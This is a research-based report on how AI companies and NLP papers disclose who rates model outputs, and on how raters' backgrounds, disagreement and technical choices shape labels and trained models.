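OpenAI disclosed far less about the raters for o3, its flagship model in May 2025. The evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these concern new data from people, including raters. They cover the largest sources of such data, the instructions each source received, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the companies' answers in separate reports. The table compares four of them: the *OpenAI Transparency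 Report*, the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the *AI21 Transparency Report* and the *IBM Transparency Report*.

| | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | AI21 Jamba 1.6 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new human data | Not disclosed | Own teams and unnamed vendors | Own team | None acquired |
| Instructions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for this model | Summary | Not applicable |
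| Pay | Not disclosed | "Fair", but no figure | $60,000 to $150,000 | Not applicable |
| Location | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Israel | Not applicable |
| Protections | Not disclosed | Wellbeing standards for vendors | None described | Not applicable |
| Points, out of 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI but scored no better on these indicators. It described the workers' tasks and the standards it expects of vendors, but withheld further details to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. It had published instructions for raters in earlier research, but the scorers could not tell whether it still used them.

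IBM earned all three points by stating that it had acquired no new human data. Human judgments may still have reached its model indirectly. IBM licenses data from Scale, which is best known for selling human-labelled data, and generated some of its training data with models from Mistral and Microsoft. If raters helped train those models, their preferences could have passed into IBM's data, and IBM may be unable to find out who they were.

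AI21's answers are more informative but not entirely consistent. The company didn't list human-made data among the ways it acquires data, but then described an internal team that rates and corrects the model's responses. Its account of how people choose between responses closely follows the index's sample answer. AI21 may well work this way, but companies write these answers themselves.

### What the transparency index leaves out

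A company can earn all three points without disclosing its raters' number, age, sex, ethnicity or languages, because the index does not require this information. It has to name a country only if at least 25 percent of a source's workers live there, so a company whose raters were spread evenly over five countries would not have to name any. A company can also earn the point for pay, location and protections by saying that it does not know about them. This rewards honesty, but it means a full score does not guarantee useful information about raters.

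Google, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba also disclosed little about how they acquired data. Google and Meta each met four of the 12 indicators on this subject, Anthropic met three, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon each met two, and OpenAI met one. These totals also cover web crawling, licensed data and other sources, so they do not show how much each company disclosed about raters.

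SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which human annotation services they used. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 came late. Vendors' customer lists are not a reliable substitute, because Lambert reports that some vendors have named companies they had never worked with. He adds that vendors' standard contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data openly, so even a willing developer may need permission.

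Anthropic's description of its raters changed little in 2026, except for where its wellbeing standards can be found. The Claude 4 card referred readers to a services agreement on the company's website. The Claude Opus 4.8 card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, says the standards are in procurement contracts, which outsiders may not be able to read.

It is hard to say whether disclosure about raters has worsened across the industry. The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had made several indicators stricter, added 55 new ones and left only nine unchanged. The clearest sign of decline is that only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025 submitted reports, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. Disclosure about raters was already poor before 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani,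 2025) listed data labour among the topics on which most companies had remained opaque in the first two editions.

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the difference between companies to organisational choice. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher on average, and IBM, Writer and AI21 took the top three places. One possible reason is that business customers ask more questions before they buy. If so, pressure from large customers might lead to rater disclosures sooner than public pressure would. Signing the EU's code made little difference to what companies revealed about their data. Signatories scored slightly higher overall, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

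### How Community Alignment documents its raters

The Community Alignment dataset shows how much a large company can disclose when it wants other researchers to use its data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, whom Meta hired through a data-labelling platform. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. All went through training, and the researchers used attention tests and checked raters' written explanations to catch careless work.

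The dataset links each comparison to the person who made it, so other researchers can compare groups or give some raters more weight, which they cannot do with a table of totals. At least ten people rated the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can also see how much people disagree about the same text. Raters explained their choices in 44 percent of comparisons. These explanations could help researchers tell whether two groups disagreed about values or read the instructions differently.

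Zhang and colleagues compare their dataset with two earlier ones, Anthropic's HH (2022) and PRISM (2024), which contains people's conversations with 21 models. The table adds two calculations to their figures. The last row uses the design-effect formula for repeated labels from the same people, on the assumption that lasting differences between raters account for a tenth of the variation in labels (ρ = 0.1).

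| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters linked to comparisons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
| Average comparisons per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Equivalent number of independent labels | about 1,100 | about 10,000 | about 31,600 |

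HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but on this assumption it provides only about a ninth as much information about average opinion. A reader who knew only the number of comparisons would rank the two datasets in the wrong order, so readers need the number of raters too. The figures in the last row are probably too high for all three datasets, because the formula assumes that every rater in a dataset made the same number of comparisons, when in practice some make far more than others.

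The documentation also states the limits of the sample. Zhang and colleagues call their subsets "balanced" rather than "representative" because they matched people only on age, gender and ethnicity. For a separate survey of 15,000 people, they also matched on education and region. About 1,400 of the raters in Community Alignment fall outside the balanced subsets, so a developer that trained on the whole dataset could not rely on that balance. Pay also varied by country, which could complicate comparisons between Indian and American raters, for example, but the paper explains how Meta set the rates.

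Community Alignment also records how the competing responses were produced, which matters because raters can choose only from what they see. If every response to a grieving user is secular, a religious rater cannot express a preference for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling often produced such narrow choices, so they asked a model to write several responses reflecting different values, and raters chose among four. A developer could recruit a representative pool and still learn little about its members' values if it showed them four versions of the same answer.

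### When a model does the rating

Models now do some of the rating, which limits what readers can learn from even a complete description of the human raters. Anthropic described the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model first answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgements help to train the reward model. In the original version, a model compared answers for harmlessness, while people still compared them for helpfulness.

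OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, also relies on written rules. It trains a model to recall OpenAI's safety policies and reason about them before answering. A second model, given the policies, grades the answers, so this part of the training needs no human-written answers or ratings.

Other tasks do not need a judge. In 2025 DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning largely with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matched the known solution or a program passed its tests. Lambert describes a similar shortcut for teaching a model to follow instructions. The developer asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then for one without that rule. The developer then records the first poem as the better response to the request with the rule, without anyone comparing the two.

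Nobody outside the leading developers knows how much of their feedback still comes from people, but Lambert says that many new teams skip human preference data because it is so expensive to collect. They instead use AI feedback or a reward model trained by someone else, which may reflect the preferences of raters they know nothing about. Where developers still pay people, much of the work is now writing prompts or attempting tasks at the limit of what models can do.

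AI developers still use paid human work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off. That averages about 2,700 for each of the roughly 50,000 people who had access to its feedback platforms over a similar period. An exchange is not necessarily a rating, so the figure does not show how much of the training data came from people.

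Users are raters too when they click a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers from a chatbot. A developer may use this feedback to train a model or only to evaluate it. Users who give feedback may differ from those who don't, much as volunteers for health studies differ from other people. A disclosure that covered only paid raters would leave out the users who give feedback.

Because judgments now come from so many sources, an accurate description of the human raters can give the wrong impression of a model. Suppose a developer recruits a carefully balanced pool of people to make 5 percent of its comparisons and uses an AI judge for the other 95 percent. The people pick response X over response Y 60 percent of the time, but the judge picks X only 30 percent of the time. X wins 31.5 percent of all comparisons, so the reward model scores Y higher. The published table would describe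 the human raters correctly, even though they usually preferred X.

A small group of people can also have far more influence than their share of the labels suggests if the developer uses their answers to test an AI judge, because those answers set the standard for every judgment that follows. Zhang and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-4o in some experiments and checked it against 120 comparisons labelled by hand. The judge agreed with 85.8 percent of the labels for one pair of values and 78.3 percent for another. With only 120 comparisons, the second figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

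The people who write a constitution or policy have even greater influence, since an AI judge may apply their words millions of times. In that case, readers would learn more from the text of the principles and the names of those who approved them than from the demographics of a crowd that rated a few examples, unless the developer claimed that its principles reflected public opinion.

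## Audits of rater reporting in research papers

Researchers who submit papers to the leading language technology conferences must answer written questions about their raters. Their papers usually report where the raters came from, which is more than most large AI companies reveal. Few of the papers give the raters' ages or genders, and only about a quarter report how well the raters knew the language they were judging.

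### How an AI model audited 1,603 papers

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The papers appeared from 2018 to 2025 in venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. A task is one job that raters did under one set of instructions, such as labelling tweets as hateful or scoring a model's summaries. The team counted tasks because a single paper can include several, for example when crowdworkers build a dataset and the authors' colleagues then test a model on it.

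The audit records 26 categories of information about each task. Some describe the task, including its purpose and whether the paper released the raters' instructions. The rest cover agreement between raters, workload, recruitment and qualifications, pay, quality control and personal background (age, gender, country of origin, country of residence, education and political orientation). No category covers race or ethnicity, the characteristic that medical auditors have studied most, so the audit cannot show how often papers report it.

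Twelve academics first coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand. At least two of them read each paper independently and then settled their disagreements. This cost about €6,300 in staff time, and at the same rate, coding all 2,667 tasks by hand would have cost more than €230,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro coded them for €8,300.

The team measured the model's accuracy with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two people coding the same task had an average alpha of 0.59, while the model had 0.61 against the final human answers. The final answers were easier to match because people had already corrected their mistakes. Against individual people's first answers, the model's alpha was 0.60, and it gave exactly the same answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for another person. The model was therefore about as reliable as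 one careful reader, but careful readers often disagreed. Its alpha was above 0.85 for age and gender, which a paper either states or leaves out, and about 0.4 for recruitment and expertise, which require more interpretation.

Each task also received a score, the number of items reported divided by the number that apply. Agreement between raters, for example, does not apply to a task with one rater, and most of the background items apply only to subjective topics such as hate speech or humour.

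### What papers say about their raters

Papers reported how they recruited raters for 90 percent of tasks, the raters' expertise for 87 percent and the number of items rated for 86 percent. They released usable instructions for 34 percent, gave raters' language proficiency for 24 percent and described training for 19 percent.

The audited papers reported raters' personal details even less often. The counts in the paper's appendix, added together, show that they reported country of residence for 14 percent of tasks, gender for 6 percent, age for 5 percent and country of origin for 2 percent. They reported political orientation for 15 of the 2,667 tasks. They mentioned pay for 56 percent of tasks, including cases where they said only that the raters were unpaid, and gave a specific sum for 28 percent.

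Two of the higher figures are misleading. The 87 percent for expertise includes the 40 percent of tasks that needed no special knowledge, so papers described raters' actual expertise for only 47 percent of tasks. Education was counted as reported for 40 percent of tasks, but the model was instructed to count it whenever a paper called its raters experts. That rule could account for about four-fifths of those cases.

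The true reporting rates across the field may also be lower, because the team found papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation", and papers that mention raters there may describe them more fully. However, a missing detail doesn't mean bad practice, since researchers may have trained their raters well and not mentioned it.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues present Haber and colleagues (2023) as an example of thorough reporting. That study hired 14 raters through Upwork to label 15,000 social media comments from Singapore as attacks or harmless. The paper gives the raters' nationalities, ages, genders, ethnicities and languages, and reports that all three raters of a comment agreed only 49 percent of the time. Because it also reports that 13 of the 14 raters lived in Indonesia or Malaysia, readers can see that the labels might not show what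 Singaporeans find offensive.

Few papers on subjective topics disclose this much about their raters. As a group, these papers reported background details somewhat more often than other papers, but their reporting was no better overall. Fewer than 35 percent reported that their raters were native speakers.

### Thinner reporting when raters test models

Papers that built a dataset described their raters more fully than papers that evaluated a model's outputs, and the gap lasted throughout the period. Evaluation papers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. The purpose of the task was a much better predictor than the year of publication of whether a paper reported quality control.

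More than half of the tasks in the audit involved evaluating outputs. A claim that people preferred a new model depends on who those people were. Authors may still see the raters in an evaluation as a final check, unlike the labels in a dataset paper, which they may see as the main product. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that in some evaluations the authors served as raters without saying so, even though they had a stake in the result.

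Documentation of raters is also thin for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) scored the public documentation of 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, and five collections of captioned images. Each could earn one point for mentioning a subject and a second for providing the information in a form that users could inspect, such as a data field. Nine of the 16 mentioned something about their raters, but none earned the second point. All 16 earned both points for documenting where their content came from.

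This is a small, hand-picked sample, and 12 of the 16 date from 2021 or earlier. Collections of web images and captions may have had few raters to describe. But researchers still use many of these benchmarks, and the people who wrote the reference answers can affect the scores. Nayeem and Rafiei took 12 correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and changed only the spelling (for instance, from "color" to "colour") or the date format. The test's exact-match scoring rejected eight of them.

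### Did the 2022 checklist help?

The ACL's responsible research checklist began at its North American conference, NAACL, in 2022. Authors complete it when they submit a paper. According to ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main ACL conferences, it asks whether the paper includes:

- the full instructions that raters received;
- how the authors recruited and paid them, and whether the pay was adequate;
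- how they obtained consent, and whether an ethics board approved the work;
- the raters' basic demographic and geographic characteristics.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested the checklist's effect with an interrupted time series. They fitted a line to the scores for 2018 to 2021 and extended it to estimate what would have happened without the checklist. They then looked for a jump in 2022 and a change in slope afterwards. Scores had been rising steadily before the checklist. They rose modestly in 2022, with no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and then grew more slowly than before. The growing number of model evaluations cannot fully explain the slowdown, because scores for dataset tasks levelled off at about the same time.

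This result is disappointing for the checklist's supporters, but it doesn't prove that the checklist is useless. From 2020, an earlier ACL form asked authors with new data whether they had described their instructions to raters and their quality control, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced its own checklist in 2021. Some of the improvement before 2022 may therefore have come from the same kind of rule. The forecast is also a demanding benchmark, since it assumes that reporting would have kept improving at the same pace after authors had made the easiest changes. It is based on only four years of data, and there is no comparison group of conferences without a checklist.

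The score only roughly measures what the checklist was meant to change. The checklist's section on raters clearly covers only three of the ten items that apply to every task: instructions, recruitment and pay. A paper also scores the same whether it states only that raters were paid or gives their hourly rate. The figures for individual items are more informative.

| Item | Does the checklist ask for it? | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
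|---|---|---|---|
| Anything about pay | Yes | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific sum or rate | Yes | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Usable instructions | Yes | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Country of residence | Yes | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | Yes | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | Yes | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Number of raters | No | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Language proficiency | No | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | No | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Filtering of poor ratings | No | 28.1% | 23.9% |

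Reporting of pay and instructions increased greatly, as the checklist's designers probably hoped. Reporting of the number of raters also increased greatly, though the checklist's section on raters does not ask for it. Some of these increases may have begun before the checklist, since overall scores were already rising. The checklist clearly did not make demographic reporting normal. Authors had to answer a question about it, but more than nine in ten tasks from 2022 to 2025 were reported without the raters' ages or genders.

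### Pay at NeurIPS in 2021

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023), an earlier review of papers that collected data from crowdworkers, found a much clearer effect from a narrower checklist question. In 2020, four of 34 such papers at NeurIPS (12 percent) disclosed crowdworkers' pay. The 2021 checklist included a question about the estimated hourly wage and the total spent, and 26 of 48 papers (54 percent) disclosed pay that year. The share reporting raters' demographics, which the checklist did not mention, stayed at about 10 percent.

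ICLR, a similar conference, provides a rough comparison. In 2021 it adopted a code of ethics that did not ask about pay, and the share of its papers disclosing pay stayed at 13 percent. A general change of attitude among AI researchers would probably have raised the share at both conferences. The samples are small, but the other conference's jump from 12 to 54 percent is too large to dismiss as chance.

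NeurIPS used the same checklist to ask for links to ethics board approvals "if applicable", but disclosure of ethics review barely rose, from 18 to 19 percent. Authors may have decided that this request did not apply to them, whereas anyone who hires crowdworkers has a wage to report.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that 90 percent of psychology papers using crowdworkers reported demographics. Most of those papers studied the workers' own behaviour, which makes their backgrounds more obviously relevant. Ten of the 22 NeurIPS papers that studied behaviour reported demographics, so the type of research explains only part of the gap between the two groups of papers.

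### How reliable the answers are

Researchers fill in these checklists themselves, and a "yes" may be wrong. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 submissions that had used the earlier ACL form. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with a "yes" to every question did worse than this pattern predicted. Some researchers had probably ticked every box without checking. But for 14 percent of the submissions with new data (650 papers), researchers admitted that they had not described how they collected it.

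Answering "no" on the current ACL checklist has few consequences. ACL Rolling Review accepts a "no" if the authors give a reason, but it can reject a paper without review if the answers are wrong or misleading, or if the authors systematically fail to give reasons or point to the relevant sections. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted at the EMNLP conference in 2025. In the main track, they judged 44.9 percent of the explanations for a "no" to be inadequate, often because they were very short or blank. In six percent of checklists, answers to detailed questions contradicted the answer to the general question above them.

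ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers from that conference onwards, which lets outsiders study the answers. Checklists had not usually been public before, although those from the ACL's 2023 conference were. Authors may take more care when colleagues can see that they left an explanation blank.

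The medical audits show that a different kind of form can improve reporting. Nearly all recent US trials in ClinicalTrials.gov report participants' sex, while NLP papers give raters' gender for 6 percent of tasks. The registry has set fields for the numbers, whereas the ACL checklist has authors state whether the numbers are in the paper. A checklist can remind authors to describe their instructions or explain raters' pay, which are hard to reduce to a number. But it does not produce figures that readers can easily compare, which is why Kunilovskaya and colleagues needed an AI model to read 1,603 papers. A fixed field for raters' ages would make them easy to compare, provided that teams had collected the data.

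## Does a rater's background change labels and models?

Raters from different backgrounds give different average ratings on some tasks, most clearly when US raters judge whether text is offensive or unsafe. But background poorly predicts how any one person will rate. In the main study that trained models on ratings from different groups, swapping one group for another changed the models' behaviour by three to five percentage points. Some technical choices, such as how to settle disagreements between raters, had much larger effects.

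### Safety ratings in DICES

When only about three raters label each item, researchers can't compare how two groups judged the same text. Google researchers avoided this problem with DICES, a dataset that later studies still reuse (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). They had 123 Americans each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and later discarded 19 raters for careless work. A second part of the dataset covers 990 conversations and has raters in India as well as the United States.

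*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both parts, with 252 raters in all. In its main example, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the person returns. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Women and men differed by six percentage points.

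In a case like this, the makeup of the pool can decide the label. In a pool of only Black and White raters, "unsafe" would lose its majority once White raters made up more than 59 percent. But the 34-point gap is based on 48 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points, and the researchers chose this conversation to illustrate their argument. Across all the conversations, they found strong effects from combinations of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also found that Indigenous raters reacted especially strongly to more harmful conversations, but only ten raters were Indigenous.

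Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In 30 percent, the experts judged the reply unsafe and the majority judged it safe, while the reverse happened in 4 percent. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so the gap may reflect their knowledge of company policy as much as any skill at spotting harm. Which labels are better depends on whether the developer wants to apply its policy or learn the public's opinion.

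### Offensive and impolite text

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that covers everyday text instead of chatbot replies. Raters judged how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were, among other tasks. The dataset has 45,000 labels from 1,484 raters and records their gender, race, age, occupation and education, according to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024). It became standard evidence that ratings vary with background across several tasks.

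*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) supports that view for race and education but not for gender. The study combined ratings from POPQUORN with ratings of how intimate tweets were, for a total of 43,402 ratings by 971 people. It had 23 open models rate the same texts, then scored how closely each model matched each group of raters, with 1 for a perfect match. Models without the extra training that turns them into assistants matched White raters better than Black raters by 0.089 on average, which is equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.047 for the assistant versions. Every model matched college-educated raters best, while the average gap between men and women was below 0.01.

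If Black and White raters had rated alike, only sampling noise could have made the models match one group better. Noise was a concern because the average text had about six ratings, but the team checked its results with two methods designed to guard against it.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. In one of the study's examples, four men and four women rated a comment that criticised old politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Both groups had the same average rating, but the men all chose one of two neighbouring points near the middle of the scale, while two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Eight people are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general.

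Occhipinti and colleagues told models to answer as members of minority groups would, which a developer with few Black raters, for example, might do to fill the gap. These instructions moved the models' ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of the minority groups named. The effect was strongest for ratings of offensiveness, where the developer would most need the missing raters.

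### Preferences in different countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations between 21 models and participants born in 75 countries. Participants chose what to discuss and scored up to four models' replies to each opening message on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

The models' ranking depended on where the participants came from. One Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied considerably, and the other regions had far fewer participants each than the UK and US, whose samples filled at least 600 of the 1,500 slots. Some of the regional differences are therefore probably noise.

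Groups also discussed different topics, which complicates the comparison. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel. A model that handled elections badly would score worse with them even if younger people would have judged the same replies just as harshly. Topic differences cannot explain all the disagreement, because people still disagreed when they had asked almost identical questions, such as whether God exists.

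Kirk and colleagues also tested how the choice of raters affects the choice of model. They repeatedly drew 100 US participants, picked the model those people scored highest and checked how well it suited everyone else. Models picked by groups of men tended to suit the whole US sample less well than models picked by representative groups. Models picked by groups of White participants suited the whole sample slightly better but suited non-White participants worse, which an overall average would not show. No choice of raters could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was the favourite only 45 percent of the time when shown beside three others.

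In the survey behind Community Alignment, a successor to PRISM, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. Substantial numbers of people in every country favoured each combination of values, so knowing that a rater is Brazilian or Italian reveals little about which reply they will prefer. A developer could recruit equally from all five countries and still miss, for example, the more religious people in each.

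### A study of 550 raters that found little difference

On some tasks, different groups of raters give almost the same answers. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote about 2,300 dilemmas like those people bring to chatbots, such as whether a manager should admit to a frightened team that he is frightened too. Each dilemma offered a choice between an action that showed a trait, such as empathy, and one that showed the opposite. The 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, made about 23,000 choices. The table gives the percentage-point differences between groups in how often they chose the action that showed the trait.

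| Trait | England and United States | Women and men | Largest gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Emotion regulation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Empathy | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Impulsiveness | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The largest gap was between raters under 35, who chose the empathetic action 47 percent of the time, and those aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41 percent of the time.

These figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so differences in opposite directions could cancel out. If 70 percent of women and 30 percent of men chose the empathetic action in one dilemma, and the percentages were reversed in another, both sexes would average 50 percent. Each dilemma had ten raters, too few to check for this. The study also did not report results by ethnicity, politics or religion. Even so, it is useful evidence that a developer collecting opinions on everyday social problems may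 gain little by balancing its pool for age and sex.

### Why group averages predict individuals poorly

Suppose raters in group A give a chatbot's reply an average harm score of 55 out of 100, and raters in group B give it an average of 60. Within each group, the ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With 500 raters in each group, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 2 of every 1,000 studies if the groups did not really differ, so researchers could be confident that they do.

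Knowing a rater's group would hardly help anyone guess how that person rated the reply, because group membership accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in ratings. If someone picked one member of each group at random, the member of B would give the higher rating 56 percent of the time, barely more often than chance.

The small gap can still change a label. Suppose the developer counts any rating above 57.5 as a vote for "harmful". About 54 percent of group B would then vote "harmful", compared with 46 percent of group A, so the majority verdict of a large pool would depend on which group the raters came from. This happens only when opinion is closely divided. If both groups averaged around 90, the same five-point gap would not change the verdict.

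Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how well background predicts individual ratings. They combined five datasets, including DICES and parts of POPQUORN, for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 US raters. They trained a language model to predict the label a particular person would give a text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number that let the model learn that rater's habits from their other labels, or both.

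When the model had seen other labels from a rater, demographic details improved its predictions somewhat, but the rater's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number did not substantially improve predictions further. For raters the model had never seen, demographics made almost no difference.

The researchers then found that demographics had helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater had a unique combination of traits. If a dataset has only one Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to learn her personal habits. If the model had learned how groups tend to rate, it would also have improved for people who shared their combination with many others, but it gained little for them.

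This is strong evidence against guessing individuals' ratings from four demographic facts, but it does not show that the groups have the same average ratings. A slightly higher average in one group does little to help a model predict each person's exact label. DICES also had only 104 usable raters, too few for a model to learn much about how each group rates. The study did not cover politics, religion or country. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and co-authors with a different result, in which demographics improved predictions and rater identification numbers made them worse.

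A developer can learn more about a rater from a record of their past votes than from a demographic profile. The profile is still useful for checking whether a pool of raters leans one way on average or omits a group altogether.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Differences in raters' labels matter most if they carry over into the trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced these differences from the raters to the finished models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

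Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White raters did. The statistical method estimates odds, so the gaps are probably smaller than these figures suggest. If half of White raters scored a reply above a certain level, odds 44 percent higher would mean 59 percent of Black raters did so. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha on toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44.

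The researchers then trained seven small open models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. They also varied the rating scale, the training method and how they handled disagreement. The table shows how much each choice changed the models' scores, averaged across the seven models.

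| Choice | Options compared | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity* | | |
| Raters' sex | Women or men | 3.5 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 4.4 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or use the majority vote | 8.4 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or use only unanimous ones | 20.3 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 13.9 |
| *Emotional awareness* | | |
| Raters' politics | Liberal or conservative | 4.9 |
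| Raters' ethnicity | White or Black | 4.6 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 5.5 |

DPO stands for direct preference optimisation. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several replies and rewards those that score better than the others.

For toxicity, the raters' sex mattered less than any of the technical choices. Ali and colleagues emphasise this pattern, but their results for emotional awareness are more mixed. The raters' politics and ethnicity affected emotional awareness almost as much as the training method did. These effects were also sizeable compared with the total benefit of training, since DPO raised emotional awareness by only about eight points.

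How disagreement was handled mattered partly because it changed the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the replies, so keeping only the unanimous ratings discarded most of the dataset. But the amount of data does not explain the whole effect. Averaging the ratings and using a single rater's answer both left one label per reply, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 22.9 points and the single answer by only 14.6. Keeping every rating reduced it by 24.2 points. The other raters' opinions evidently contained useful information, some of which a majority vote discards.

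The ethnicity results are harder to interpret because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' replies. Models trained on White raters' answers scored higher for emotional awareness. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that open models used as judges tend to agree most with White raters, and they cite similar results for two commercial models. If the same is true of GPT-4o-mini, some of the 4.6-point difference may reflect that agreement rather than greater emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but they did not report whether it agreed equally well with Black and White raters.

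Ali and colleagues did not vary the raters' guidelines, and no study seems to have trained models on different groups' ratings under different guidelines. The nearest evidence is the 34 percent disagreement in DICES between the crowd and the experts who write the guidelines. It suggests that instructions could matter a great deal, but it concerns labels, not trained models, and the experts' experience could also explain some of the disagreement. Researchers could separate the effects of guidelines and experience by giving half of each demographic group a detailed policy and the other half only a general question about harm, then training a model on each set of ratings. If detailed guidelines made the groups' models behave alike, background would matter less for developers that use such guidelines.

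The replies that raters see can matter more than who the raters are. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of steering models towards particular values, such as traditional ones. All four worked poorly when the candidate replies came from ordinary sampling, even with the replies in PRISM, which came from 21 different models. On average, only 15 percent of ordinary sets of four replies contained one that expressed traditional values. When the replies were deliberately varied, as in Community Alignment, the figure rose to 60 percent and all four methods worked much better.

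### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters often contradict themselves, although all these comparisons assume that a rating reflects a stable opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had scored near-identical material. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in a fifth of these pairs. One participant scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

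They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

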